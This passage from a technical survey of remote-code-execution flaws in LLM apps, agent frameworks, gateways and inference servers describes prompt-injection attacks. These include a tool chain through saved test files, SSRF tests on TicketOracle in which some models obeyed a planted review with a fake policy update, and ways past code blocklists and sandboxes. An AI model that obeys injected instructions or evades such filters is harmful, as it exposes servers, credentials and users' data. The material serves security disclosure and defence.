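All six demonstrations involve coding agents that routinely run commands, so they are stronger evidence about such agents than about public web services. In the spreadsheet app, the same kind of injection would run code on the app server, where it could reach every visitor's files. A developer's machine usually serves one person, but it may hold source code, cloud credentials and permission to publish the next version of an app. An attacker who starts there may therefore reach the server later.

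### When one tool writes and another executes

Some of these attacks need several steps because no single tool both accepts the attacker's text and runs it. Consider an agent with two tools:

```python
def save_report(name, text):
    path = check_inside(WORKSPACE, name)
    path.write_text(text)

def run_checks():
    subprocess.run(["pytest", WORKSPACE])
```

The `save_report` tool checks that a file is inside the agent's working folder, then writes text to it. The `run_checks` tool starts pytest, a common program for testing Python code. Pytest searches the folder for files whose names mark them as tests and runs the code in them.

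If a hostile web page induces the model to call `save_report` with the name of a test file, the next call to `run_checks` will execute the saved "report". A reviewer who checks each function separately would pass both, because `save_report` accepts untrusted text but never executes anything, and `run_checks` executes code but takes no arguments that could carry untrusted input.

Many analyses miss this path because it goes through the disk. An analysis that tracks taint from variable to variable marks `text` as untrusted, but it loses the mark when the program writes the text to a file, unless it also models files. It can miss a connection through a database, a message queue or the agent's memory in the same way. A chain works only if the attacker can influence what one tool stores, and another tool later reads it from the same place and treats it as code, a template or a command.

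Testing every combination soon takes a lot of work. Reviewing 20 tools individually takes 20 reviews, but an agent with those tools has 380 ordered pairs of different tools and 6,840 ordered sequences of three. Most are harmless, so testers need a way to find the pairs in which one tool's output can become another's input. ChainFuzzer, another research tool covered in a later section, searches for such paths.

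The last step of an attack chain doesn't have to be a tool call. In the Semantic Kernel attack that used the Startup folder, Windows ran the script. A monitor that watched only the agent's tool calls would have recorded a file transfer but not the script running on the host.

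## Why have model refusals and code filters not stopped these attacks?

The spreadsheet app runs any code the model writes, so its only protection is that the model may refuse. Some real apps and frameworks also have a filter that can reject code before it runs, or they run the code in an environment isolated from the server. Researchers have found ways past refusals, filters and isolation, sometimes all in the same product.

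### How reliable are a model's refusals?

LLM developers train their models to refuse some harmful requests, and an app's developers can add rules to the prompt template. In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested both protections with TicketOracle, the concert-ticket assistant described earlier. Their attack was server-side request forgery rather than RCE. In server-side request forgery, an attacker induces a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly.

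TicketOracle's server also ran an administrative program that accepted connections only from the same machine. An outsider couldn't contact it, but the assistant's tool for fetching web addresses could. The attacker could only chat with the assistant and post concert reviews. The researchers tried five attacks:

- **Port probing:** the assistant contacts a numbered port on the server, and its reply reveals whether a service is running there.
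- **Data leak:** the assistant fetches users' records, including phone numbers and home addresses.
- **Deletion:** the assistant opens an administrative address that deletes a user or an event.
- **Blind request:** the assistant opens an address that changes something on the server but returns an empty reply.
- **Planted review:** the attacker hides an instruction in a review, and the assistant reads it when another user asks about the concert.

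The researchers made ten attempts at each attack on each model. An attempt succeeded if the assistant sent the request and repeated the result to the user. For the blind request, they checked the server's log instead. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Deletion | Blind request | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
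| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt. The researchers also tried techniques like those Pedro and colleagues had used on database chatbots, but these failed against the newer models.

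Other models refused less predictably. GPT-oss never revealed the users' records and Gemini refused to probe a port, but both carried out the deletion every time. A developer who saw only the refusals might wrongly assume that these models would also refuse more harmful requests.

Ten failed attempts are also weak evidence that an attack can't succeed. An attack that works once in 20 attempts has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row if the attempts are independent. The attempts on TicketOracle weren't independent, because all ten took place in one conversation, with the earlier refusals in the model's context. In the port-probing test, Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words. The researchers also didn't refine their prompts after a model refused, which a determined attacker would do.

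If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1%, an attacker who can make 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The last column of the table comes from a version of TicketOracle with a stricter prompt, which listed the addresses the assistant could fetch and told the model to refuse all others. This prompt blocked the four direct attacks on every model. The researchers changed the planted review to include a fake policy update claiming that the administrative address was now on the list. Six models resisted, but Llama complied in all ten attempts, up from six.

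Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on Llama. But they had also changed the review, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. It does show a weakness in keeping a rule in the prompt, since a stranger's text in the same prompt can claim to amend the rule.

Some of these findings should carry over to RCE, because the attack takes the same route until it reaches the sink. Models will probably differ in their resistance there too, and one model's refusals may again depend on the wording and source of the text. The success rates don't carry over, because the attacker in TicketOracle supplied a complete web address that the model only had to pass on, while an RCE attack may need the model to write a program. However, in a data-analysis app the model routinely writes programs, so a harmful request may stand out less.

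Liu and colleagues noticed that a long prompt template can make attacks harder, even if developers didn't intend it to. In LangChain, a plain request to run code was enough. PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables, placed the user's question inside a much longer template that described the table and the expected output. The attack text was short by comparison and out of place, and the model often failed to write the malicious code.

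Liu and colleagues suggest that the template diluted the attack and diverted the model's attention, or that the model's safety training took effect. They report no experiment that distinguishes between these explanations. They could restore the attack by adding text that overrode the template or the refusal, and they needed such text for 11 of the 17 framework flaws that they triggered with prompts. The 17 include only flaws they managed to exploit, so the figures don't show how often the technique fails.

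### Why can't a filter list every dangerous word?

A code filter checks the model's code before the app runs it, so it doesn't rely on the model to refuse. The simplest kind is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words or patterns that might include `exec`, `open` and `import`. Blocklists are short, fast and easy to add to an existing app.

However, Python code can reach a function without naming it. Every value in Python, even an empty piece of text, is an object with a link to its type. That type links to the more general type it derives from, and these links lead up to one ancestor shared by all types. From there, a program can find the other types in memory, some of which lead to functions that control the operating system. An attacker's code can start from a harmless value and follow these links without using any of the obvious words.

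A developer can also forbid the names of the links, but Python can assemble a name from fragments while the code runs, so the full word never appears in the text that the filter checks.

Permitted libraries provide further ways around a code filter. A data-analysis app usually has to permit pandas, which loads other modules for its own use, including ones that work with the operating system. Code that can use pandas may be able to reach those modules through it.

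A better blocklist would not solve the problem completely. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever perform a particular action. Any filter must therefore reject some harmless programs or let some harmful ones through, and a blocklist lets through whatever its developers didn't anticipate.

PandasAI's developers had taken more precautions than most. In 2023, the library's custom sandbox restricted the keywords and functions in generated code and the environment in which the code ran. Liu and colleagues escaped it using Python's built-in features, including the links between types. They had to get past both the template and the sandbox in the same prompt, because getting past only one wasn't enough. They also found that the sandbox allowed generated code to read and write files, so an attacker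 who wanted only file access didn't need to escape it (CVE-2023-40976).

*CVE-2023-39661* (2023), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, locates one of the PandasAI flaws in a function called `_is_jailbreak` and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. The function's name suggests that it was part of the defence.

NVIDIA researchers later bypassed PandasAI's import restrictions, jailbreak protections and allowlists, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure. Allowlists, which permit only what they name, are generally safer than blocklists, but an allowlist that includes a large library may also permit whatever the code can reach through that library.

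LlamaIndex had a similar history. Its `PandasQueryEngine` originally ran the model's code without checking it (CVE-2023-39662). The developers responded with a restricted evaluator, which included a function named `safe_eval`, but Liu and colleagues bypassed it through a third-party library. NVD's *CVE-2024-3098 Detail* also records a bypass, demonstrated by creating a file on the system.

Ready-made filters may not cover these attacks either. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian examined Guardrails AI, a framework that supplies checks for LLM-integrated apps, and found that its validators didn't directly apply to most of their attack scenarios. One exception was a validator for SQL.

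### Flowise: a rule, a blocklist and Pyodide

Flowise is an open-source tool for building LLM-integrated apps in a drag-and-drop editor. Its CSV Agent works much like the spreadsheet app and also runs model-generated Python on the server.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) describes the agent's protections in version 3.0.13. The template instructed the model to use only table operations and warned that the app would reject anything else. A function then checked the model's code against a list of forbidden patterns. Code that passed ran in Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, which browsers use to run programs in isolation.

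An attacker could send the agent a question without logging in. One pattern was meant to reject every import except pandas and numpy, but it didn't account for everything an import statement can contain, so a script could pass the check and still load a module that runs system commands. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8, and the developers fixed it in version 3.1.0.

GitLab published that entry on 21 April 2026. Two days later, Flowise's developers received a report of another prompt injection flaw in the same agent, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's vulnerability reporting programme, released this advisory on 9 September. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) explains that in version 3.1.1, an attacker could still make the model write a script that passed the blocklist and ran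 with the server program's permissions. The attacker again didn't need to log in. Flowise fixed it in version 3.1.3.

The same release fixed several related flaws. One let attackers get past the filter with Unicode characters that look like ordinary letters, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-70470* (2026). Python converts some of these characters to ordinary letters when it reads a name, but the filter checked the text before that conversion. The bypass reopened flaws that the developers had already patched in the CSV Agent and another agent. GitLab classifies it under CWE-184, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs".

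Attackers could also get past the filter without disguising letters. In OSV's *CVE-2026-69256*, a logged-in user could configure the agent to call a pandas function that deserializes a stored object. Deserialization can run code, but the call contained none of the words the filter blocked. The user supplied the call directly, so the attack didn't need the model.

A filter also has to check all the code that an attacker can influence. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69264* reports that Flowise never applied its validators to the template for the agent's start-up code. A user with permission to edit an agent could insert a crafted file setting there. If the agent was publicly available, any visitor's request would trigger the code.

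Pyodide did not contain the attacks because Flowise ran it on the server. Pyodide lets Python code call functions in the JavaScript environment around it, and on a server these can include functions that start other programs. According to GitLab's entry on the look-alike characters, the attacker reaches the operating system through this connection. Running Pyodide in the visitor's browser would keep the code off the server, a defence that a later section covers.

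### What if isolated code shares a folder with the host?

Auto-GPT used Docker, a more established form of isolation. A Docker container has its own file system, but its operator can share folders from the host by listing them in a configuration file, `docker-compose.yml`.

Before version 0.4.3, one of Auto-GPT's configurations shared the entire project folder, including the configuration file itself, with the container. Malicious Python in the container could rewrite that file, according to GitHub's *GHSA-x5gj-2chr-4ch6*. The next time someone started Auto-GPT, Docker would read the altered settings on the host, which could let the attacker take control of the host system without breaking Docker's isolation.

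The flaw (CVE-2023-37273) affected people who copied the project's repository and started Auto-GPT with Docker from its main folder. The official Docker instructions suggested a different configuration file. OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1. For users who couldn't upgrade, the developers recommended adding two lines to the list of shared folders:

```yaml
volumes:
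- ./:/app
- ./docker-compose.yml:/app/docker-compose.yml:ro
- ./Dockerfile:/app/Dockerfile:ro
```

The existing first entry shares the whole folder. The other two make the configuration file and the Dockerfile, which contains the container's build instructions, read-only. Code in the container can still change the rest of the folder.

A related flaw affected people who ran Auto-GPT directly on their own machine. In that setup, Auto-GPT ran each piece of generated Python in a temporary container that should have had no access to files outside a working folder. But OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023) reports that Auto-GPT didn't check a file name it received with the code, which made a sandbox escape possible. Semantic Kernel's download helper had a similar weakness because it didn't restrict where it saved files.

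Liu and colleagues judged that Auto-GPT's container protected the host. This does not contradict the existence of these flaws, because they examined version 0.4.7 and the developers had fixed both flaws in 0.4.3.

### What do these failures have in common?

In each case, the attacker could influence something the barrier depended on. TicketOracle's list of permitted addresses was in the same prompt as the attacker's review. Flowise's filter checked how code was written, which an attacker could control through the model. Auto-GPT's configuration file was in a folder that the supposedly isolated code could change.

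Using several barriers together may help less than it seems. Three barriers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their failures were independent, but attackers can test their code in advance. Flowise, PandasAI and LlamaIndex are open source, so an attacker can install a copy and adjust a script until it passes the filter and reaches the host. The same script will then pass the filter on any server with the same version and settings. The main uncertainty left is whether the model will write the script.

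Once a script passed Flowise's filter, it could use all the permissions of the server program. Correcting one pattern in the blocklist didn't reduce the access of the next script that passed.

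## How can the web software around the model be taken over without a prompt?

An attacker can send a web request straight to a part of the software that runs code or changes settings. The request never reaches the model, so neither the model's refusals nor a filter on its output can stop the attack. Visual workflow builders, such as Flowise and Langflow, and gateways, such as LiteLLM, have had many of these vulnerabilities. A flaw in the general web software they are built on can also expose them.

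### Why are builders and gateways so exposed?

Langflow is a workflow builder, in which people assemble an app by connecting boxes on a canvas. Each box is a component with Python code that users can edit. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature". Anyone who logs in can run Python on the server, and Langflow deliberately has no sandbox, so the login is the main barrier between a stranger and the server.

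Gateways mainly pass requests along, but they also run code. A LiteLLM administrator can register an MCP server, which the gateway then starts as a program on its own machine. The Hacker News (2026) describes this as a design trade-off rather than a bug, and concludes that an attacker who becomes an administrator can effectively run code.

A weak default login setting can expose the whole server. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), an advisory about Langflow, notes that automatic login is on by default, which means the server gives a superuser's access token to anyone who requests one. LiteLLM checks logins only if the operator has set a master key, according to Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*, and many operators who do set one keep the example from the documentation. These defaults are convenient on a developer's laptop but dangerous if someone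 copies the setup to a public server.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, about 295, accepted the example key or required no key. If the operator hadn't configured authentication, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator. The scan couldn't include gateways on private networks, so the figure doesn't apply to all installations.

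An intruder who controls a gateway can steal the provider keys it holds and can also alter what passes between the app and the model. The Hacker News describes a demonstration that used LiteLLM's callbacks, extension code that runs on every request, to replace the model's reply with a forged tool call. When a developer typed "hello", the attacker gained a command line on the developer's machine. The attacker didn't have to manipulate the model, because the developer's software accepted whatever the gateway returned.

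### How did Langflow's code checker run the code?

Langflow has an endpoint (a web address where a program accepts one kind of request) that checks the Python users write for their components. Researchers reported a flaw in this code-validation endpoint in 2023 (CVE-2023-40977). In February 2025, Horizon3.ai reported that anyone who could reach the server could still use the endpoint to run code without logging in (CVE-2025-3248).

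The endpoint didn't simply run whatever it received. It handled the text in three steps:

1. It parsed the text and picked out the import statements and function definitions.
2. It loaded each module named in an import statement.
3. It compiled each function definition and passed it to `exec`.

The third step looks harmless, because defining a function doesn't run the instructions inside it. However, Python does run some other parts of a definition immediately. This ordinary function writes a message with a time beside it:

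```python
def log(message, started=time.time()):
    print(started, message)
```

The default value of `started` is an expression that Python evaluates as soon as it executes the definition, so Python reads the clock even if nothing ever calls `log`. An attacker could put a harmful expression in the same position, and the server would run it while checking the function.

Sunkavally used a decorator, an expression placed above a function, normally to modify the function's behaviour. Python evaluates a decorator when it defines the function. After the CVE became public in April 2025, another researcher published an attack that used a parameter's default value instead. With either method, an attacker could read the server's environment variables, which included the superuser's name and password.

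Parsing alone would have found syntax errors without running any code. Executing the definition can reveal a few more mistakes, such as a default value that refers to a missing name, but only by evaluating the attacker's expression.

Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, by requiring a login. At the time, Censys, a company that scans the internet, could see more than 500 Langflow servers. The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), classifies the weakness as missing authentication (CWE-306) and notes active exploitation. The fix left `exec` in place, so a logged-in user could still run code through the endpoint. Sunkavally points out that such users could run code anyway, and questions why Langflow distinguishes ordinary users from superusers.

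### Why couldn't a login fix the next Langflow flaw?

A year later, another Langflow endpoint turned out to have a similar flaw (CVE-2026-33017), but this endpoint was meant to work without a login. Langflow calls each app a flow, and users can make a flow public, for example to offer a chatbot to visitors. When someone opens a public flow, the server builds it by loading its components and their code.

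The endpoint accepted an optional field, `data`, containing a complete flow. If a visitor supplied it, the server used that flow instead of the copy in its own database, which was the only one it should have used. The visitor could therefore put their own Python into a component. OSV traces this code through ten steps to `exec`. The code could run while the server was still building the flow.

An attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, which appears in its shared link. If automatic login was on, they could instead obtain a superuser token and create a public flow themselves. That superuser access already let them run code, so the flaw mattered most to operators who had secured the builder by turning automatic login off and then shared a flow. Any visitor to their chatbot could take over the server.

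The advisory recommends removing the `data` field from this endpoint rather than requiring a login, because a login would stop the public from using public flows. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version. OSV lists 1.8.1 as the last affected version, but NVD also lists 1.8.2 and several development builds of 1.9.0 as affected, so the full 1.9.0 release or later is the safer choice. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March 2026, eight days after the advisory.

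### What could a LiteLLM user with a limited account do?

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that LiteLLM's default role, `internal_user`, lets people call models and manage their own keys, while `proxy_admin` controls the whole gateway. The gateway therefore has to check both who a caller is and what that caller may do, but several of its endpoints checked only the caller's identity.

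One was `/config/update`, which changes the gateway's settings (CVE-2026-35029). According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), any logged-in user could use it to register a new route whose handler was their own Python code, which LiteLLM would then run. They could also replace the administrator's username and password and log in with the new ones. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, adds that the Python code could come from cloud storage.

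The same endpoint allowed a less obvious attack through the dashboard's logo. LiteLLM serves whatever file the logo setting points to, without requiring a login. A user could point the setting to a file containing passwords, then open the logo's address to read it. Zenity Labs reproduced this with a read-only account on version 1.74.0. *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*, an advisory from the security consultancy SEC Consult, recommended a thorough professional review of the whole product as well as the patch.

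Another flaw, CVE-2026-42271, was in two LiteLLM endpoints for previewing an MCP server before saving it. The preview request included the command for starting a local server. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), LiteLLM ran this command on its own machine with its own permissions. Anyone with a valid key could send such a request, even if the key had very limited rights. As with Langflow's code checker, the developers had treated a test as safer than the real operation, although both ran the same kind of input.

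When a gateway forwards a request to a model provider, it attaches the organisation's key for that provider. According to Palmer, an attacker could exploit CVE-2026-59823, a server-side request forgery flaw, to redirect these requests and expose the keys. This doesn't run code on the gateway, but it lets the attacker use models at the organisation's expense.

A later flaw, CVE-2026-84377, had the same result. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* attributes it to checks that missed destinations placed in nested fields and other parts of a request. Like Flowise's blocklist, these checks didn't cover every form the dangerous input could take.

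### Which LiteLLM flaws needed no account?

LiteLLM can pass an app's requests to MCP servers, and the endpoint for this had its own login check. Some users log in through an outside service such as GitHub, so their access tokens aren't LiteLLM keys. When a token failed LiteLLM's check, the program treated it as coming from one of these services and let the request continue with an empty identity. Shriki found that a made-up token was enough to open a session (CVE-2026-59822).

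LiteLLM has a setting that makes an MCP server available to every user, and the empty identity counted as a user. The attacker could therefore use the tools on any server shared this way. They could run queries if the server had a database tool, or execute code if it had a tool that ran commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8.

Averlon's *CVE-2026-42208* describes another flaw, an SQL injection in the key check itself. LiteLLM pasted the caller's key into the text of a database query, so a stranger could read the gateway's database, which holds credentials, and might be able to change it. runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* reports that attackers could chain several LiteLLM flaws to execute code, and that the official container images run the gateway as root, the account with the most permissions.

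| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What it allows | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account | Changing settings, reading files, running code | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid key | Running commands on the gateway | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | Network access | Reading and possibly changing the database | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Obtaining provider keys | 1.83.9 |
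| CVE-2026-59822 | Network access | Using MCP tools open to all users | 1.84.0 |

Sources disagree about which version fixed CVE-2026-35029. The advisory gives 1.83.0, while Palmer gives 1.83.9 for both this flaw and CVE-2026-59823. Zenity Labs found that version 1.81.0 already rejected the attack. Version 1.84.0 is late enough to include every fix in the table, whichever account is right.

That version is no longer recent enough to be safe, though. *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a vulnerability intelligence company, listed another command injection in LiteLLM's handling of MCP configurations (CVE-2026-136535) as exploited on 26 November. CVE-2026-145672, which lets a stranger read files on the gateway, followed on 6 December. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026) rates its severity 10.0 and listed no known exploitation that day. The fixed versions are 1.103.10, 1.104.8,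 1.105.6 and 1.106.5. Reading a file doesn't run code, but if the file contains the master key, the attacker can become an administrator and start programs.

### Is it a flaw if an administrator can run code?

LiteLLM lets privileged users write custom guardrails, which are pieces of Python that the gateway runs to check its traffic. Shriki showed that these users could run any code on the server as root through a guardrail (CVE-2026-59821).

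LiteLLM's developers scored the flaw at 2.1 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives it 7.2. The scores use different versions of CVSS, but the ratings still differ greatly, with the project calling the flaw low severity and Red Hat calling it important. Red Hat bases its rating on the result, full control of the gateway's process. A lower rating makes sense if only trusted administrators can use the feature and they can already start programs.

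That assumption fails on the gateways in Shriki's scan that accepted the example key or no key, because anyone could act as an administrator there. It also fails if a limited user can become an administrator, as CVE-2026-35029 allowed. Obsidian Security found three more flaws (CVE-2026-47101, CVE-2026-47102 and CVE-2026-40217) that together let a user with the default role become an administrator and then achieve RCE. An operator therefore can't judge the guardrail flaw by its score without also knowing how well the gateway protects its administrator role.

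### How can a flaw outside the AI software remove the login?

LiteLLM uses Starlette, a general-purpose Python library for building web services. A flaw in Starlette, CVE-2026-48710 or "BadHost", could let attackers bypass LiteLLM's login check.

A web request contains a path, which identifies the page or endpoint, and a Host header, which names the website. Starlette combined them to rebuild the full web address, but didn't check that the Host header was a valid name. An attacker could exploit the difference between the original path and the rebuilt address:

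1. The attacker requests a protected endpoint and includes a malformed Host header.
2. Starlette rebuilds the address, and the malformed header makes it appear to have a different path.
3. The app's access check reads the rebuilt address, finds a path that needs no login, and lets the request through.
4. Starlette uses the original path to deliver the request to the protected endpoint.

Apps were vulnerable if they based access decisions on the rebuilt address instead of the original path, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710*. Starlette's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.1, which ignores malformed Host headers when building the address. LiteLLM had a separate Host-header bypass (CVE-2026-49468), which its developers fixed in version 1.84.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026).

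On 1 June 2026, Horizon3.ai confirmed that an attacker could use the Starlette flaw to reach LiteLLM's MCP preview endpoints without a key, then use CVE-2026-42271 to run a command. The Starlette flaw doesn't run code by itself, but *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* rates the combination at 10.0. The attack affected LiteLLM 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 when installed with Starlette 1.0.0 or earlier, and Horizon3.ai advises upgrading both.

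Starlette is easy to overlook because operators usually install it only as a dependency. FastAPI, a popular toolkit for Python web services, is built on it, so an organisation may have many copies without having chosen the library. Whether each service is vulnerable depends on how it checks access.

The timing also shows a problem with ranking flaws separately. LiteLLM's developers published their fix for the preview endpoints on 8 May, when the attack seemed to require a valid key. An operator might reasonably have postponed the update because only known users had keys. After the Starlette flaw became public on 26 May, an attacker could combine the two flaws to run commands on an unpatched gateway without a key.

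## How can inference servers and model files let an attacker in?

An attacker may be able to run code on an inference server by sending a message to one of its internal connections, or by getting its operator to load a malicious model file. Most of these flaws are LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, though the flaw in vLLM's tool-call parser, described earlier, is an exception.

### Why do inference servers talk to one another?

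The largest models don't fit on one machine. A model with 400 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 800 GB, while a server with eight 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs) has only 640 GB of GPU memory in total. Operators therefore split the model across several GPUs or machines. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results before the next layer. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few whole layers and passes its results to the next machine.

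Machines also share the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Some operators use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate replies, so the first group has to send the cache to the second.

This traffic recurs for every token, and any delay slows the reply. PyTorch, the library that performs much of vLLM's computation, has no authorisation for these channels "for performance reasons", according to vLLM's *Security* page. It also sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. The developers assumed that only the operator's own machines could connect. An answer on vLLM's forum, *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, likewise describes the server's extra sockets (network connection endpoints) as intended only for internal use.

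### How can loading data run code?

A program that sends an object to another machine must first turn it into bytes. The receiver then rebuilds the object from those bytes, which is called deserialization. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, is popular because it can handle almost any Python object with no extra work.

A pickle file or message is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Some supply numbers or text, and others tell Python to call a named function with particular arguments. Pickle needs these calls to rebuild some objects, such as dates. But the sender can name any function that the receiver can import, including one that runs operating-system commands. Python calls the function while loading the bytes, so the receiver can't inspect the finished object before the function runs.

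LMDeploy, another inference server, had a check that came too late for this reason. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

```python
message = socket.recv_pyobj()
if not isinstance(message, CacheFreeRequest):
    reject(message)
```

The first line receives the bytes and unpickles them. The second checks that the result is the expected type of request, but by then any function named in the message has already run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* gives this flaw (CVE-2026-76850) a severity score of 9.3.

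Formats such as JSON can represent text, numbers and lists but have no instruction for calling a function. They are less convenient because the developer has to write code to convert each kind of object.

### Copied code and unsafe sockets

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack unpickled messages from an unauthenticated socket using `recv_pyobj`, a convenience function in the Python version of the ZeroMQ messaging library. Meta fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-50050) by switching to JSON. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* describes how the researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files between projects, and SGLang's vulnerable file opened with the comment "Adapted from vLLM".

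Modular replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact format similar to JSON. NVIDIA instead made TensorRT-LLM check a code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret. That fix suggests speed doesn't fully explain why authentication was missing, at least for the short messages that coordinate the machines. When Oligo Security published its account, Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

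vLLM's flaw (CVE-2025-30165) mainly helps an intruder spread from one machine to others. According to the maintainers' account in OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026), secondary machines connect to the primary one and unpickle what it sends, so an attacker must first take over the primary machine or redirect its traffic. Oligo Security describes the flaw as critical and fixed by the project's move to a new engine, but the maintainers write that they "decided not to fix" the old engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advise anyone still using it across several machines to secure the network.

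Two vLLM features for moving the KV cache had flaws that were easier to reach. One was an integration with Mooncake, a system for sharing the cache between machines. vLLM's developers fixed a pickle flaw there in version 0.8.0, according to OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025). About six weeks later they disclosed a similar flaw, fixed in version 0.8.5, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) notes that the vulnerable sockets listened on all network interfaces, so any machine with a route to the server could try to connect. Servers that didn't use Mooncake were unaffected.

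The other feature, PyNcclPipe, let operators specify a private network address for its traffic. PyTorch used that address only for outgoing connections and opened its listening socket on every interface. An operator could follow the documentation and still expose the port. vLLM 0.8.5 forces PyTorch to use the private address, according to OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025), which scores the flaw (CVE-2025-47277) at 9.8.

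### LMCache and the flaws of 2026

LMCache is an open-source program that stores and shares the KV cache for servers such as vLLM. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that the inference processes contact over ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that an attacker could run code on this server by sending it a single message, without logging in (CVE-2026-105192, severity 9.8).

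Most of the message was in MessagePack, which should have been safe, but LMCache had defined an extra MessagePack type whose contents it unpickled. The server did this while reading the message's arguments, before checking what type of message it was, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026).

By default, the LMCache server accepts connections only from its own machine. Operators have to change that setting to share a cache between machines, and the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, opened the port on every network interface. The official container images also ran LMCache as root.

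The flaw had no fix at first, but version 0.5.6 fixes it by replacing pickle with a MessagePack format that accepts only listed types, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), published on 16 October. The developers also changed the example deployments to listen only on the local machine and stopped running the containers as root. Versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 and the test releases of 0.5.6 are vulnerable.

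LMCache was one of several projects with this kind of flaw in 2026, long after Oligo Security had publicised the pattern.

| Software | CVE | What unpickled the attacker's message | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-26220 | A web connection between machines that read prompts and write replies | 1.1.0 and earlier |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060 | Sockets for image and video generation and for split serving | No patch at disclosure |
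| KTransformers | CVE-2026-26210 | The scheduler's socket | Up to 0.5.3 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | A backup system for models divided into "experts" | Not specified |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | A socket for messages between serving machines | 0.9.2 to before 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | The shared cache server | 0.3.9 to before 0.5.6 |

LightLLM's vulnerable connection didn't use ZeroMQ, so searching only for that library would have missed it, as Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) shows. KTransformers opened its socket on all network interfaces, according to OSV's *KTransformers Unsafe Deserialization RCE via balance_serve* (2026). Orca Security reported that SGLang's maintainers hadn't responded to its disclosure of the earlier two flaws. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) recorded another unauthenticated SGLang socket. Most of these flaws require an optional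 feature for multi-machine serving, so a small installation on one machine may be safe even if a large commercial one is not.

### Memory errors

Even without pickle, an attacker can run code on a server by corrupting its memory. Programs in C and C++ can write to memory by address, and the developer has to check that each write stays within the space set aside for it. Without that check, an attacker may be able to overwrite unrelated data, such as the address of the next function to run. This usually crashes the program, but a carefully placed write can redirect it to code the attacker chooses.

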